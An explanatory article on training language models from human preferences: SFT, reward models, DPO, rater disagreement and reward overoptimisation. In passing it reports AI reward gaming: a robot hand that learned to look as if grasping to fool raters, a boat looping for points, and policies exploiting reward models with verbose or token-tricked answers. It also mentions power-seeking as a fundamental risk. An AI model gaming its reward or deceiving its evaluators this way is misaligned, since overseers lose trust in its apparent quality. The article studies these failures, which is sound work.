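# Reward models, inconsistent human raters, and preference learning after supervised fine-tuning

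## How is a language model trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Human raters then compare answers that the model has produced, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Training on such comparisons is called preference learning. RLHF is the variety that first trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single score meant to predict what raters prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

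Learning from human preferences was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a person watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip. A neural network fitted to these choices supplied the reward. Some of the goals were easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as a backflip, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train behaviours like this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to models that summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to a broad range of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The three stages used to train their model, OpenAI's InstructGPT,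 became the field's standard recipe. These were supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then showed how to train on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two answers to the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Both give much the same advice in different tones. The blunt answer tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests practising once, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting.

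A model that has only been pretrained may well produce neither, because it has only learned to continue text. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders, the sort of text that surrounds such a sentence on the web. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

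### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT supplies the habit of answering. The developer collects prompts with good answers, often from paid writers (Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 training prompts for this stage), and trains the model to make those answers probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

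Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, a word or piece of a word. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns that token the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the examples. If an answer had three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model would produce the whole answer 9% of the time and the loss would be $-\log 0.09$, or 2.41. Training lowers the loss by raising those three probabilities.

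The online RLHF Book, a later edition of Lambert's text, notes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. The data differ, and developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. If the warm answer is in the training set, SFT makes it more likely, token by token, but the loss has no term for the blunt answer. Preference learning works on whole answers and also uses the answer to avoid.

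### Collecting the comparisons

After SFT the model can answer the panicking user, but its answer differs each time because it samples its words at random. Suppose it gives the blunt answer once and the warm one another time, and a rater picks the warm one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (w for winning) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for losing). "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that both answers in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, and the pair can still be useful.

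Raters can either rank answers against one another or give each answer its own rating, say from 1 to 5. Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as additional information. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning their preferences. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback's builders, for example, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt in their widely used dataset with a randomly selected lower-rated one.

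Comparisons themselves come in several formats:

- **Two clips or two answers.** Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, in which case each clip got half the credit, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair dropped out of the data.
- **Graded scales.** On a five-point scale the rater marks whether the first answer is much better, better, level, worse or much worse. An eight-point scale has no middle and so forces a choice. Developers often reduce the grades to a plain better-or-worse label before training.
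- **Rankings.** Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to order between four and nine answers at once. Four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36, so a single ranking goes a long way, though pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data; they cured this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.
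- **Thumbs up or down.** Users of a deployed chatbot often judge a single answer with nothing beside it. That gives no pair, and some algorithms accept such labels directly.

Some pairs need no human rater. For a math problem with a known solution, a program can label a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

### The reward model

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries, and asking a person each time is impractical. Developers therefore train a reward model on the raters' comparisons and use it to score the answers instead. They usually start from the SFT model and replace its final layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. The reward model can be much smaller than the language model it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter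 language model, partly because training a reward model of that larger size could be unstable.

Raters supply choices, though, and the reward model outputs scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, links the two. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

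The function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into 50%. If, for illustration, the warm answer scores 2 and the blunt one scores 1, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, the assumption implies a 73% chance that a rater picks the warm answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would imply the same chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where only the gap between two players' ratings matters for the odds of the game. Since the zero of the scale is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

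To find the scores, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and the average runs over all preference pairs. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the rater actually made. With scores of 2 and 1, a rater who picks the warm answer adds a loss of 0.31. A rater who picks the blunt answer adds 1.31, and training on that label pulls the two scores together. If 73 raters in every 100 pick the warm answer, the two pulls balance at a difference of 1.

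This approach assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, note that real preferences violate this assumption. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and they differ between people.

### The reinforcement-learning step

At this stage the language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over answers. The training program draws a prompt, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using about 31,000 prompts. The prompts need no labels because the reward model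 scores the answers. Reinforcement learning is necessary because text consists of separate tokens. The program cannot change a word slightly to see whether the score improves, so it has to sample whole answers and reinforce the better ones.

Score alone is not the target. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

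The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's current answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed and is normally the SFT model the policy started as. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

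Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence relative to the reference model.

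Suppose only the two answers exist, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the rewards are 1 for the warm answer and 0 for the blunt one. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the warm answer $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. The value of the objective at a few possible policies shows why training should stop there:

| Share of warm answers | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
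|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | **0.62** | 0.68 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 | **0.72** |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

A policy that always gave the warm answer would collect the most reward and lose more than it gained in penalty. (The 73% here is how often the model gives the warm answer. The 73% in the reward-model example was how often a rater would pick it. The figures coincide because the score gap is 1 in both cases and $\beta$ is 1.)

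The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave the warm answer only 10% of the time, the same rewards would raise its share to 23% at $\beta = 1$ and to 45% at $\beta = 0.5$. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

This calculation is easy with two possible answers, but a real model has far too many for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, so RLHF approaches the solution by sampling. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model to them.

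### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round $Z(x)$ with a piece of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues solved the optimal-policy formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for the warm answer and the blunt one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the policy and the reference model can compute. Put into the reward model's loss, it gives the DPO loss:

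$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y_w)$ measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become than it was under the reference model, and $\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. The logarithms of these ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, serve as the two scores. Minimising the loss widens the gap between the scores. The developer needs only the preference pairs, the policy and a frozen copy of the reference model.

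At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that a rater prefers the warm answer is 50%. Suppose the policy then moves from an even split to 80% warm and 20% blunt. The ratios are now 1.6 and 0.4. The first is four times the second, so the implied chance is 80% at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is only 67%, so the policy has to move further to match the same labels. If 73% of raters prefer the warm answer, the loss is lowest when the policy gives that answer 73% of the time for $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time for $\beta = 0.5$. RLHF arrives at the same values by first training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it.

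Each update raises the probability that the language model gives the chosen answer and lowers the probability that it gives the rejected one. The update is larger when the model's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the method could make the model degenerate.

RLHF and DPO share an optimum in theory but can behave differently before reaching it. In RLHF, the penalty applies to every answer the policy samples during training. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimum and not during the steps toward it, which they think is why DPO overfits more easily.

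### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, or from a close earlier version of it. Off-policy data come from other sources, such as another company's chatbot, a human writer, or a public dataset of answers from many models. If the SFT model wrote the warm and the blunt answer, the pair is on-policy for the training that follows, but the same pair would be off-policy if a researcher had downloaded it from the internet.

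In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly refers to answers from the current version of the policy. Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for preference data, to mean answers from the current family of models. RLHF involves both senses, because its policy trains on answers it has just produced, while its reward model trains on older comparisons. For InstructGPT, most of those comparisons used answers from the SFT models, and some used answers from policies already trained with PPO.

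Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which researchers call an offline setting. Whether those pairs are on-policy depends on which model wrote the answers. A developer can also repeat the process by sampling new answers from the updated policy, collecting new judgements and running DPO again. If the pairs come from a public dataset and the SFT model behind them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first building a substitute reference model by supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers.

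## Why is it hard to state what a model should be rewarded for?

A developer who could write a formula for good answers would not need raters, but formulas tend to capture something close to the goal instead of the goal itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an early example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal was to finish the race quickly, but the program was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the best strategy under that reward was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly, which the boat did instead of finishing the course.

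Researchers had the same problem with text. A conventional reward for training summarisation models was ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, blamed this exact matching for repetitive and incoherent sentences.

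Suppose a developer wrote a rule for scoring replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation, with one point for sympathy, one for each piece of practical advice, and a deduction for length. A model could earn most of the points with a stock phrase of comfort and ten two-word tips. To patch the rule, the developer would soon have to define when sympathy sounds false and which advice is useful the night before. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute the problem to tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs, which they consider virtually impossible to formalise. Preference learning relies on people being far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling it out.

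### What changes when the reward is learned

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list not having to write a reward by hand among the method's main advantages, and add that a learned reward can be harder to exploit. But the developer then depends on what raters notice and on what their choices reveal. The same survey describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell whether the hand was moving towards the object or only into their line of sight to it, and the hand learned to do the latter. This happened because the raters approved of what they saw in images that left out depth, not because a formula was faulty.

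Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF. They consider 13 tractable, meaning that better methods could reasonably deal with them within RLHF. They call the other ten fundamental because improvements may ease them, but overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, biased or malicious raters; careless mistakes; raters who cannot see everything relevant; skewed choice of examples | People judge very hard tasks badly; people can be misled; good feedback costs more; quick forms of feedback carry less information |
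| Reward model | Evaluation is difficult and expensive | One person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward cannot represent a diverse society; correct labels can still teach the wrong pattern; training exploits any flaw in the reward |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to run well; adversarial prompts; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Failures in new situations even after correct rewards; a tendency of optimal agents to seek power |
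| Reward model and policy together | Shifting data as the policy changes; deciding when to collect new labels | None |

The survey classifies problems as tractable or fundamental by judgement, and describes the line between the two as soft. It classifies the robot hand problem as tractable, for instance, since a developer could show raters more of the scene. It classifies four of the five reward-model problems as fundamental. One of these is the use of a single reward for a diverse society, which the survey's appendix describes as a limitation of AI alignment in general, so abandoning RLHF would not be enough to avoid it.

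### One score for many qualities

A rater who prefers a warm answer to a blunt one may have weighed tone, accuracy and length, but reports only a choice. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model compresses into one number. The rater's culture and the screen layout also affect that number. If warm answers also tend to be longer, the comparisons alone may not show whether raters liked the warmth or the length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a rater rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

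A reward model's score can depend on the prompt, so in principle the model can put accuracy first for a question about drug doses and tone first for a question about feeling nervous. But it has to infer those weights from raters' choices, and sometimes the data leaves out information that affected a rater's judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

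They tested its effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole dataset, without marking which instruction raters had followed for each label. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one harmful answer and one safe one.

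| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but still favoured the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The harmlessness model favoured the harmful answer far less often, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing the two aims in one score is one cause of jailbreaks. Their evidence comes from reward models, and they did not train chatbots with these scores to count the harmful answers. Developers can also score each quality separately, for instance with a rubric (a written list of criteria), but someone must still decide how much each quality counts.

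### Differences without a level

The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, so adding any number $c(x)$ to every answer's score on prompt $x$ doesn't change the fit, and the number can differ between prompts. Two wrong answers to a medical question could score 5 and 4 while two excellent answers to a history question scored 1 and 0, and both sets of scores would fit the raters' choices perfectly. *costs v rewards v preferences*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls reward models "entirely relative" for this reason and describes pretraining as their only grounding.

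This does not affect the idealised reinforcement-learning step. In the formula for the best policy, $c(x)$ multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes that factor. The undetermined level matters when someone uses the score as a grade, such as to decide whether an answer is good enough to show to a user. A trained reward model always produces some level because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt give no evidence that this level is right.

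The gap between two answers' reward scores measures how reliably raters pick the higher-scoring answer, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of action. The evaluator always values type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its value. B's average value is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward favours A.

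When raters disagree, their votes can also hide how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 vote and a reward gap of zero. Numerical ratings would record intensity, but people find them harder to give, and different people use the same scale differently. Casper and colleagues call this trade-off between rich and quick feedback a fundamental problem.

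### A single stable scale

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. A person must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C (transitivity). Two further axioms, continuity and independence, govern choices between gambles. Lambert argues in his lecture that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complex matters.

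The Bradley–Terry model requires a consistent order, and the gaps between scores must also add up. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. The actual rate may well differ, and then no set of scores can match all three results.

In the extreme case, raters' combined preferences are circular. Suppose one rater ranks three answers by accuracy as A, B, C, a second ranks them by warmth as B, C, A, and a third ranks them by brevity as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, calls this a Condorcet cycle. One person can produce the same cycle by always picking the answer that wins on two of the three criteria. A reward model fitted to these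 votes gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several proposals that would replace the Bradley–Terry model because a single score per answer cannot represent such patterns.

### Raters who want different things

Standard reward-model training pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them. If raters want different things, the fitted reward has to combine their conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. They applied this result to hidden context, but Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back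 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

The proof is short. Let $P(i \succ j)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and suppose they compare every pair equally often. At the minimum of the loss its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for answer $i$, counting each opponent as one contest. The right side is the number of wins answer $i$ actually gets. If we add half a win to both sides for each answer's contest with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

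With three answers, 60% of raters might rank A over B over C while the other 40% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and every rater prefers B to C. Adding up the shares gives A 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins, B 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 and C 0.4. B has the most, so the fit ranks it first. Solving the equations with A's score set to 0 gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

| Pair | Share of raters who prefer the first | Share the fitted reward predicts |
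|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and for A against B the error reverses the result. More labels would not help, because the calculation already uses the true shares. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other answer head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can pass over such an option. A loses here even though it is the majority's favourite, so Casper and colleagues' statement that the majority wins when preferences differ is true with two answers but not in this example.

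Reinforcement learning can turn the small gap into a large one. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B 95% of the time. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), it would always give B, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows for RLHF in general.

Whether B is the wrong choice depends on what the developer wants. No rater puts B last, while 40% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. Critics of the rule object that it rewards blandness. What should concern a developer more is that the order depends on things that have nothing to do with A and B:

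- **The other candidates.** Without C, A would score about 0.4 above B. With C in the pool but sampled less than half as often as each of the others, A would still come first. A language model that produces many paraphrases of one answer changes these frequencies without any rater changing their mind. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, names independence of irrelevant alternatives as the key assumption of the Bradley–Terry model. It means that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available.
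- **How the developer prepares the labels.** Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. Here that would leave A with two victories, B with one and C with none, so the same raters would put A first.
- **Honest reporting.** If just over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B would drop below A. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can gain from misreporting in this way.

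Even when raters are honest and choose between only two options, their votes don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, that information may decide whether they can afford to go. Including it would give the greater average benefit, but because most users prefer to leave it out, the fitted reward is higher for answers that omit it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. Some methods represent groups of raters separately, which at least keeps the disagreement visible.

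Real reward models do not exactly meet the theorem's assumptions, because they have limited data and cannot score each answer independently of the others. This can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights must also fit many other comparisons, and the best overall fit may get the unanimous one wrong. The proof does not show how often this happens.

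### When one scale is good enough

An imperfect reward can still improve a model if it scores better answers above worse ones often enough among the answers the model actually gives. For open-ended answers, the alternative is usually a hand-written rule with its own faults. Early experiments used scores fitted to comparisons to teach backflips and summarization, which nobody knew how to specify by hand. Halpern and colleagues, who criticize the use of a single scale, acknowledge that it has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Quality can still fall if training pushes too far against such a reward.

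Part of the loss also comes from the comparisons themselves, not from how the reward model combines them. Halpern and colleagues analyze the worst case when each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with $\eta$ measuring how sharply raters respond to differences in value. When $\eta$ is large, the best answer in the worst case is worth at least about $\eta$ times as much to the average rater as the Borda winner, and at most a constant multiple of $\eta^2$ times as much. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method of combining the comparisons has a worst-case ratio of at least about $\eta/2$, so a better method would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

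Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which pooling is safe. Each rater's value for an answer can be split into the average over all raters and a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value, except with some unusual distributions. Raters who misjudge every answer by a random amount of the same typical size meet this condition. The college students do not, because their deviations are large for the answer about the grant and small for the others. Raters' standards also must not change between labelling and use, or depend on the wording of the instructions or the order of the answers.

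A factual question with an agreed answer, or a summary that raters judge mostly on accuracy, comes closer to these conditions than a question about religion or politics. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Hidden Consensus*, where they argue that pooling judgments is reasonable when disagreement is noise but fragile when several answers are valid. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether answers to 107 prompts on local, often value-laden topics were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, so a method that kept only one would have discarded an acceptable answer.

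That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could reflect generous marking as well as several valid points of view. The participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some defended the discarded answers on coherent cultural or practical grounds. The study opens with a similar example. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward model that scores one date above the other treats a difference in how people interpret the question as a difference in answer quality.

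## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect reward model?

If a developer keeps training a policy against a fixed reward model, the score usually keeps rising, but the quality of the answers improves for a time, levels off and then falls. This is called reward overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

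In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled many answers from a language model, kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, and used a much larger reward model to measure real quality. With ten answers, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small model and 0.48 on the large one. With a hundred, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the large one.

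### How score and quality come apart

Every reward model makes errors, so some answers score higher than they deserve and others lower. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the error happens to be in its favour, and training moves the policy towards both kinds. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

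$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When the reward model's errors vary as much as quality does, half of any gain in score reflects better quality. Quality still rises with the score, so random error of this kind explains why quality improves less than the score suggests, but not why it would decline.

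The reward model learned from comparisons between answers of a certain kind. As training changes the policy's answers, the reward model's errors get worse, and quality can fall. Gao and colleagues suggest a case in which longer answers were always better in those comparisons, so the reward model scores length highly everywhere. The policy then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and the score keeps rising even though the extra text no longer helps. Lambert reports that, in practice, developers see wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, or rare tokens repeated because they happen to trigger a high score.

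### Measuring the curve

Measuring quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. They could then score the results with the gold model as often as they liked.

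They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, but the answers that come out follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the old one is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

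$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger $a$ makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger $b$ makes the curve bend down sooner. This $b$ is unrelated to $\beta$, the size of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

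The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a-2bd$, is zero. That is at $d=a/2b$, and the gain there is $a^2/4b$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, chosen for illustration, the peak comes at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 sampled answers:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
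| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $\log d = a/b-1$, where it equals $b\,d$. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak gain is 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20. In the experiment, larger reward models had this effect under reinforcement learning because $b$ fell steadily with size while $a$ stayed about the same.

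More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

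Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to the safe limit for the other.

The experiment measures the gap between two reward models. The gold model represents raters who never change their minds and always know what they want, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what is in their interest. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may share errors, in which case a gold model would miss some faults that people would notice.

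### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. In experiments with DPO and related methods, the trained models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have worsened it.

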